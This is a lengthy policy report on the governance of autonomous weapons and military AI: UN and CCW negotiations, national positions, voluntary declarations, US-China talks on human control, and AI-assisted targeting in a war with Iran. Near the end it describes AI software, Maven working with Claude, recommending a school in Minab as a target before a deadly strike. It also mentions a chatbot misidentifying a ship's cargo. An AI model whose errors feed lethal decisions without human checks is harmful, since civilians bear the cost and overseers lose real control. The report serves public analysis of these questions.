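Loitering munitions that search for radars, such as the Israeli Harpy, already exist, and the munition in the valley works in much the same way. The ICRC does not regard them as unlawful in themselves. It writes that a force using them against radars, as part of a larger attack on an enemy's air defenses, may consider the value of the whole attack when it judges the proportionality of each strike.

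For meaningful human control of this munition, the commander's staff would first have to know which features of a signal the receiver compares, how often it confuses civilian radars with military ones, and how it reacts if the enemy broadcasts a fake signal to lure it away.

The commander would then limit the mission. Military radars would be permissible targets, since they are military objectives by nature. The airport's radar would not be, even if the enemy's air force had begun using it to guide fighters. An officer could lawfully choose to attack it in that case, but could not send an autonomous weapon to look for it, because its status would depend on how the enemy was using it that day. The commander might also restrict the search to the uninhabited upper valley, limit the flight to twenty minutes, and launch one munition instead of ten.

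The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present is the most demanding. If it applied to the whole valley, it would rule out the mission because of the airport. It would also rule out most missions over towns, where an army may most want to find hidden radars.

An operator would follow the munition in flight and be able to call off the attack. If jamming broke the radio link, a strict standard of meaningful human control would require the munition to abandon the attack. The ICRC's wording is looser. It calls for supervision and intervention "to the maximum extent feasible", and where that is not feasible, the munition must have an effective way of destroying or disabling itself. A munition that nobody could call back might therefore meet the ICRC's standard if it reliably disabled itself after twenty minutes.

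The ICRC's rules would not require anyone to approve the strike, and they might not protect the radar's crew. The ban on targeting people depends on what triggers the weapon. This one reacts to a radio signal, so it could kill the soldiers in the radar vehicle without anyone breaking the ban.

### The Geneva talks and the votes in New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They set up an expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they reaffirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons but left open what that law requires.

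The campaign for a treaty gained a deadline in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts that 152 countries then voted for a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted further resolutions in the next two years:

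| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Support for the resolutions barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States switched to voting against after President Trump returned to office. Russia voted against all three. The resolutions are not binding, and a government could vote for one without promising to sign a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024.

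In Geneva, the expert group had a mandate to write "elements of an instrument" without "prejudging its nature", which let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the rolling text. The group had only ten days of meetings in 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Six days before the second session, Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, according to a later United Nations transcript.

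That consensus was weaker than it sounds, because just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. She said its references to human judgment and control set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. She also repeated her government's position that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding treaty.

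The CCW's members then met in November for their Seventh Review Conference. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary, nonbinding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate an international instrument". It did not decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. The experts are to make a recommendation once they have a draft.

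Both sides compromised. Supporters of a treaty got a mandate to draft rules, but no promise that the rules will be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted. Both assessments are fair, because the decision is an advance on the previous twelve years but falls short of the goal set for 2026.

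A government that ratifies a protocol accepts duties that last beyond the next election, and can write them into its criminal law. It can drop a voluntary framework as easily as President Trump dropped his predecessor's memorandum on AI. But the United States is more likely to join a voluntary framework, and a protocol without the main producers of these weapons would leave most of the weapons unregulated.

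Supporters have another route if the talks fail in 2028. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the CCW's members, 65 or more, could convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. During the November conference, the coalition also published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes those 98 more cautiously, as countries "supporting or open to" negotiations. Some may not belong to the CCW, and others may not want to go ahead without the great powers. Governments went ahead without them in 1997, banning anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty that the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

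### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon. It prohibits attacks on civilians, disproportionate attacks and weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The negotiators' draft repeats all of this.

The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But governments disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and each reviews its own weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires these reviews. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined it, although Pentagon policy also requires reviews. Two armies could examine the same munition and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and nobody else might ever see their reasoning. A written limit on targets would at least give them the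 same rule to apply.

Governments have often added specific rules to general ones. In 1907 they agreed that drifting naval mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control, which is close to what the ICRC now proposes for munitions that lose contact. General rules against indiscriminate attacks did not prevent landmines from killing civilians on a huge scale. Governments restricted mines in 1980 and required fencing, monitoring and limits on their lifespan in 1996. In 1997 most governments decided this was not enough for anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by contact or proximity, and banned them completely. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then.

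The objection that new rules would repeat existing law is stronger against the current draft than against a treaty in general. A protocol that banned only unlawful uses of autonomous weapons would add little, and the ICRC itself worries that the text could "merely restate" existing law. The ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today. For instance, an army could no longer use armed robots to guard a fenced strip of land that civilians never enter. The July draft lacked both provisions. If the experts leave them out again in 2028, the opponents will be largely right that the new rules repeat existing law.

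### Whether anyone could verify a treaty

Two drones with the same camera, motor and warhead may differ only in a single setting that determines whether the drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking. A technician can change that setting the night before an attack and change it back the next morning, so inspectors would learn little from counting these drones the way they count missiles.

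They would learn more from reading the software, if governments allowed it. In September, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Many governments probably agree, since an enemy could use the code to work out how to fool the weapon. The December text does not provide for international inspections and leaves testing, legal reviews and the investigation of incidents to each government.

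One way to establish whether anyone approved a strike is to have the weapon keep a tamper-evident log of what its sensors detected, which target it chose and what its operator ordered. The Senate's draft defense act would require American weapons to record some of this. But a munition destroys its log when it explodes unless it has already transmitted the data, and jamming would prevent transmission in the cases where human control is most in doubt. The government that launched the weapon would also hold the log and could refuse to release it.

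Outside experts could review a design without seeing the code. They could fly the munition past a civilian radar, send the abort command and check that it disables itself on time. These tests would catch careless designs, but not a government that later installed different software.

Limits on use are easier to check from outside. Investigators can use witnesses, satellite images and wreckage to establish that a munition circled a town for six hours or hit a bus depot, regardless of whether a person or a program selected the target. A treaty with clear limits on area, duration and types of target would therefore give them something to measure, unlike the December text's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ban on targeting people, the most valuable rule in the ICRC's proposal, would be much harder to enforce and may be the hardest to verify. When a small drone kills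 a soldier in a trench, the remains look the same whether a pilot or a program selected him.

Governments have accepted treaties with weak verification before. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet the ICRC credits it with stopping those weapons before their use became widespread. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because few armies badly needed a laser designed to blind people, whereas many want drones that keep working under jamming. The ICRC also writes that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the lasers, and it describes autonomous weapons as already in use. The comparison is closer for weapons that target people, since armies have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against objects.

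The landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports. Cheating is easier to discover than it would be with autonomous weapons, because a mine stays in the ground where anyone can identify it. Such a treaty can also fail because governments leave it openly. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the landmine treaty. They were responding to the threat from Russia, which borders all five, so better inspections would not have kept them in.

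## China, Russia and others that prefer narrower or voluntary limits

Several countries that build autonomous weapons do not want a treaty that would restrict the ones they already have. China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, India and Ukraine all accept human control in some form. They differ from the treaty's supporters mainly over how much of it to put in writing and who should judge whether a government has complied.

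### China's five conditions for a ban

China, unlike the United States and Russia, supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol for such a ban. The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so armies could still develop and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

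Chinese diplomats explained which weapons they had in mind in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- lethality, meaning a large enough explosive charge or other means to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
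- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

The diplomats suggested a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics, modeled on the protocol against blinding lasers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a weapon that lacks even one would remain legal if people were appropriately involved. China also described the list as "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower.

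The table applies the conditions to some real and hypothetical weapons, all of them lethal.

| Weapon | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Evolves | Would China's ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defense in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-radar munition in the valley, with no way to call it back | Yes, unless setting the search area counts | Yes | No | No | No |
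| Drone that searches for armed people, with no radio link | Yes, unless setting the search area counts | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same drone with software that keeps learning after launch | Yes, unless setting the search area counts | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, unless it disarms itself | Yes | No | No |

The condition about indiscriminate killing excludes most weapons. Armies have little use for a weapon that attacks regardless of the target, because they want to hit the enemy and spare their own troops, and the law of war already forbids using one. The condition about evolution excludes most of the rest, even the anti-personnel mine, which most governments have banned.

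Such a ban would not cover China's own weapons. China bought Harpy anti-radar munitions from Israel in the 1990s and later displayed a similar drone of its own, the ASN-301. Its newer warships carry rapid-fire guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Kania (2020) found that China was investing heavily in robotics and swarms, but that outsiders struggled to judge how sophisticated the results were. She noted that advances in weapons described as "autonomous" had built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

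The other half of China's paper is stricter. An "acceptable" autonomous weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". Under the Pentagon's directive, supervision is optional. The munition that nobody can call back is neither acceptable nor unacceptable in China's scheme, because it discriminates too well to be banned but cannot be suspended. The same is true of many of the weapons that armies want for use under jamming.

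China's diplomats wrote that countries should decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation". They did not call for every government to meet the stricter test, a requirement that would close the gap. In practice, the Chinese military would therefore judge whether a Chinese munition was under control.

Governments could agree on a narrow ban sooner than a broad one and widen it later, as they did with landmines. China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which any workable ban would need. But if a protocol banned only weapons that nobody fields or wants, its members would give up nothing, and they could cite it whenever somebody asked for further limits.

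Chinese officials have since described human control in more absolute terms. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement also let China look more careful than the United States. A month earlier, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry had told a summit in Spain that China would keep its weapons under human control, stay out of an AI arms race and "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. The first and third aims are compatible if control is loose enough, and none of the three comes with a test that outsiders could apply.

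### Russia's case for existing law

Russia opposes even a narrow ban. Its 2022 paper on how international law applies to these weapons appears in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russian diplomats argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that governments cannot sensibly ban something they have not managed to define. They add that a machine may make fewer mistakes than an exhausted soldier.

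These governments accept that people should control autonomous weapons but want each government to choose how. They have suggested methods such as limiting a weapon's targets, the area it covers and how long it operates. The ICRC wants much the same limits, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether they should be mandatory.

Russia has also favored a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes munitions. Under it, a drone that fires a missile and flies home could count as an autonomous weapon, but a loitering munition that destroys itself in the attack would not, even if both chose their targets with the same software.

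At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Russia objected to the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who wants a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week.

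Russia's claim that existing law is enough is less convincing because in 2019 it withdrew its recognition of the international commission that investigates serious violations of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia also has an obvious interest in avoiding new limits. Its forces use Lancet loitering munitions in Ukraine, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described another Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. That account comes from Russia's enemy, but Ukrainian forces had recovered V2Us to examine.

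### Britain, Israel, India and Ukraine

The British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence set it out in a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which says a person could be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. An officer who chose the search area for the munition in the valley might therefore be involved enough, even if nobody could call it back. The phrase has the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the ministry decides what each context requires.

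British ministers have said the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The word "fully" is crucial to that assurance because some British weapons can already search for targets on their own. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx guns, which can find and shoot down missiles automatically. The Brimstone missile can use its own radar to search an area for objects that resemble armored vehicles. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a Brimstone would be semi-autonomous if the crew fired it at a particular column of tanks, and autonomous if they chose only the area to search. The British assurance does not settle which category a given shot would fall into.

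In October 2026, 50 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules, but Britain did not join them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the governments that opposed a timetable.

Israel prefers to speak of human judgment, which it says people apply throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. It has commercial as well as military reasons to resist new rules. Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and has sold it to buyers including China, India, South Korea and Türkiye. Israeli diplomats also argue that autonomy can make attacks more precise. That may well be true of a weapon like the Harpy, but a precise strike can still hit a civilian radar, such as one at an airport.

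India voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It considers a binding treaty premature, wants the discussion to stay in the Geneva forum, and worries that controls on technology with civilian uses would hold back developing countries. It also owns Israeli loitering munitions. In May 2025 Pakistan said India had attacked it with Harops, a relative of the Harpy that can carry a camera and take orders from an operator. Pakistan has long been one of the more insistent supporters of a treaty.

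Ukraine has a stronger case for needing autonomy than any of these governments because Russia, which invaded it, also jams its drones. In early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, called fully autonomous attack drones a "logical and inevitable next step". Much of what Ukraine has fielded is less autonomous. An operator picks the target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is worst. These drones are semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Ukraine has accepted voluntary principles on military AI, but a country in its position would understandably hesitate over rules that Russia would not follow.

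### The Political Declaration and the summits

While the Geneva talks dragged on, the United States proposed a voluntary declaration on military AI and autonomy in February 2023 and launched it that November with 45 other countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Britain joined but China did not, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post.

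Governments that endorse the declaration support ten measures. Military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and people outside a program should be able to audit it. Armed forces should test it rigorously throughout its life and make sure it can detect and avoid unintended behavior. Senior officials should review high-consequence uses, according to an account published by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. Most of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so Washington was in effect inviting other countries to adopt its own approach.

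The first draft also had a clause on keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. That clause, one of the few definite commitments in the text, was dropped by November during the effort to gain signatures.

The declaration's main advantage is that it covers far more than weapons. Targeting software falls outside the Geneva talks and mostly outside the Pentagon's directive, but it is military AI, so a government that takes the declaration's measures seriously would have to test it and train people to use it. At a meeting in March 2024, the endorsing states planned three working groups. Austria was among the chairs, so it evidently considered voluntary measures compatible with a treaty.

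The Netherlands and South Korea started a second voluntary effort, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of the three summits so far has produced a nonbinding document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) is the source for the numbers of endorsements at the first two.

| Document | Endorsements | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
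| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Hague, "Call to Action", 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, "Blueprint for Action", 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, "Pathways to Action", 2026 | 45 | No | No | Yes |

Russia is not on any of the four lists. Of the 85 countries at A Coruña in February 2026, 35 initially endorsed the document. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Ukraine, Pakistan and Türkiye, but not India or Israel. Of the seven governments that led the push for a treaty in November, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the document, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not.

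The absence of the United States matters most because the usual argument for voluntary rules is that great powers will accept them when they would refuse a treaty. At A Coruña, both the United States and China refused a non-binding text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for other countries' hesitation, so the low number of signatories may partly reflect disputes unrelated to AI.

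Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, explained why the United States and China both declined to join the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes his reasons in English. As one would expect from a Chinese state newspaper, Jin wrote that Washington wants to protect its lead and write the rules with its friends. His account of China's reasons is more useful. He wrote that Beijing found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the West's advantage. He also wrote that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own military AI. That last reason would apply to almost any limit, however fair or precise. Jin added that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word.

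The A Coruña document was also weaker on nuclear weapons than the Seoul document, which had called for human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions about using them. After Seoul, a commission that the organizers had set up recommended a legally binding agreement to keep people in control of those decisions. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that governments left this out of the A Coruña text. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

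### What the United States and China have said and written

Those abstentions and votes look odd beside the one statement on human control that the American and Chinese presidents have both endorsed. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). The two governments did not sign an agreement, but both included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it.

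The statement covers a single decision and leaves both countries free to use AI in the radar networks and warning systems a president would rely on to judge whether an attack was under way. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has written that both show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

American and Chinese delegations held their first official talks on AI more broadly in Geneva in May 2024. The talks stalled, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each delegation needs technical experts alongside its senior officials. When President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only as a general area for cooperation, and nothing followed, according to CNAS (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to a new dialogue (Tsinghua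 CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026).

The new dialogue first met in September, around Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted these quiet talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI.

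Trump was more willing to talk about limits when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

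Bessent's descriptions of the agreement do not quite match. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, including which radar a munition hits. The other two cover only major operations, and a single munition used in one valley would hardly count as one. All three also use "involved" or a similar term rather than the stronger "in control". A general who ordered a thousand autonomous drones across a border would be involved in launching the operation, even if nobody chose any of the targets.

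China's account of the meeting was broader, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). That wording also covers civilian AI and does not single out military decisions. Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

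Both governments have put the narrow promise about nuclear weapons in writing, but the much wider promise about military decisions rests on one American official's memory of a conversation. Bessent may well have reported it accurately. Still, Chinese and American officers have no text to check whether it rules out a particular drone, and either president could remember it differently. Trump and Xi could write it down when they meet again, which they were due to do in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

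### Practical steps from an American and a Chinese author

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published about two weeks before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed what such a text might contain. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019 and helps inform official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), also from Reuters, describes the proposals.

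Sisson starts with the possibility that an accident could look like an attack. An AI system could malfunction or exceed its instructions and interfere with the other country's nuclear command network, whose officers would have minutes to work out whether somebody had ordered it. She wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those networks or on strategically important infrastructure. If both sides had kept to this rule, each would have some reason to believe the other when it said that nobody had ordered the attack, although the rule would not prevent every malfunction.

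Jiang proposed explicit red lines under which AI would never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would also be protected. The first would bring the Lima statement closer to a rule. The protections for civilian infrastructure would be harder to agree on, because military planners on both sides regard some of it as a target.

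He also wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. This is probably the most useful of the proposals and the least likely to succeed soon. Under China's definitions, the anti-radar munition is neither an acceptable weapon nor a banned one, and it might meet the Pentagon's standard. Both governments could say they support human control, keep building the munition, and accuse each other of breaking their word.

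Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The existing military hotline failed in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States and Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to a system in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Automated cyber exchanges could escalate long before then. The channel announced in September will have the same problem unless Xi allows a fairly junior officer to pick up the phone and say that something has gone wrong.

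MacCarthy and Schonander think the official dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices on matters such as AI failures and cyber threats, rather than become an arms control negotiation. Such an exchange is more likely to survive the next dispute over chips or Taiwan. It would not produce a definition of human control, but engineers who compared how their systems fail might discover that they mean different things by the term.

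Neither the Chinese nor the US government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. The Chinese foreign ministry department that handles nuclear weapons and missiles also handles AI, so it could consider them, whereas responsibility for AI in Washington is spread across several agencies.

### The positions side by side

The table compares four governments that resist a broad treaty with Austria and New Zealand, which want one. New Zealand's two frigates carry the same Phalanx guns as British ships, but its government does not see the guns as a reason to oppose a treaty and could expect to keep them under a two-tier approach.

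| Government | What it would ban | What human control must include | Should new rules bind? | What it deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No type of autonomous weapon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; nobody has to approve each attack | No; it prefers voluntary norms and national controls | Patriot and Aegis defenses with automatic modes; Maven targeting software |
| China | The use of weapons with all five characteristics | The ability to suspend a weapon at any time, through measures that each country chooses | Yes for the narrow ban; otherwise mostly national measures | Anti-radar loitering munitions; automatic ship guns |
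| Russia | Nothing beyond what existing law prohibits | Whatever form each government chooses | No | Lancet munitions; reportedly the V2U, which selects its own targets |
| United Kingdom | Nothing beyond what existing law prohibits, though it says it will not develop fully autonomous weapons | "Context-appropriate human involvement", by supervision or preset limits | It has not backed a mandate for binding rules | Phalanx ship guns; Brimstone missiles |
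| Austria | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Enough understanding and limits for a person to make the decisions about force | Yes | No publicly known weapon of the kind it would ban |
| New Zealand | Weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal and ethical standards | Enough control to comply with the law and hold people accountable | Yes | Phalanx guns on its frigates |

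## Does a person who approves a target control the attack?

US policy relies on human judgment but does not specify how much the person judging has to know. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision on what to shoot is true whenever an officer approves a target, even if the officer has seen only a label and a set of coordinates. Critics say this kind of approval can become a formality. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI identifies more of the targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

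An officer who approves a target controls the attack only if they would probably reject a bad one. To do that, they need some way to notice the mistake, and enough time and authority to act on it. The war with Iran has produced two test cases. In one, American officers approved a strike that hit a school. In the other, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship when someone discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

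### AI in the strikes on Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and about 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, supported almost all of these strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

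"Supported" could describe a large role or a small one. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. A planner can build a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, and the software can suggest targets, rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions. This reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

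Accounts differ on how many of the targets AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. The Times's description is probably closer for fixed sites such as bases. Albergotti's sources said that Central Command keeps a list of these, which the United States has built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Much of the software's work on the first day was therefore probably sorting and ranking places that people had listed years before.

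That makes the software sound less alarming, but it also means a mistake already in the list could reach a commander much faster than before.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

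President Trump at first blamed Iran. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility, and Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. This account therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who knew about the investigation, although several news organizations with their own sources agree on the main points.

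The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards navy base, but it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the watchtowers near it were gone and that the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school also had its own website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

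According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors warned in 2020 about long-standing deficiencies.

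The data that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command still labeled the building as military. Officers there used the data to set the missiles' coordinates. They were supposed to check what they received, and intelligence officers are supposed to refresh old records with new imagery, but The New York Times noted that this sometimes does not happen in the opening days of a war. A US official told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had conducted the strike.

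Later reports suggest that the officers had more warning than this account implies. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

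Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not look at the site before the strike. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command had only one person left doing this work, down from ten.

People carry out almost every step in this chain, and those steps could have happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong building in Belgrade as a target. Military planners assumed the agency had checked it, and the resulting airstrike killed three people in the Chinese embassy.

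### What AI contributed to the strike

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists. But in September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation that cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

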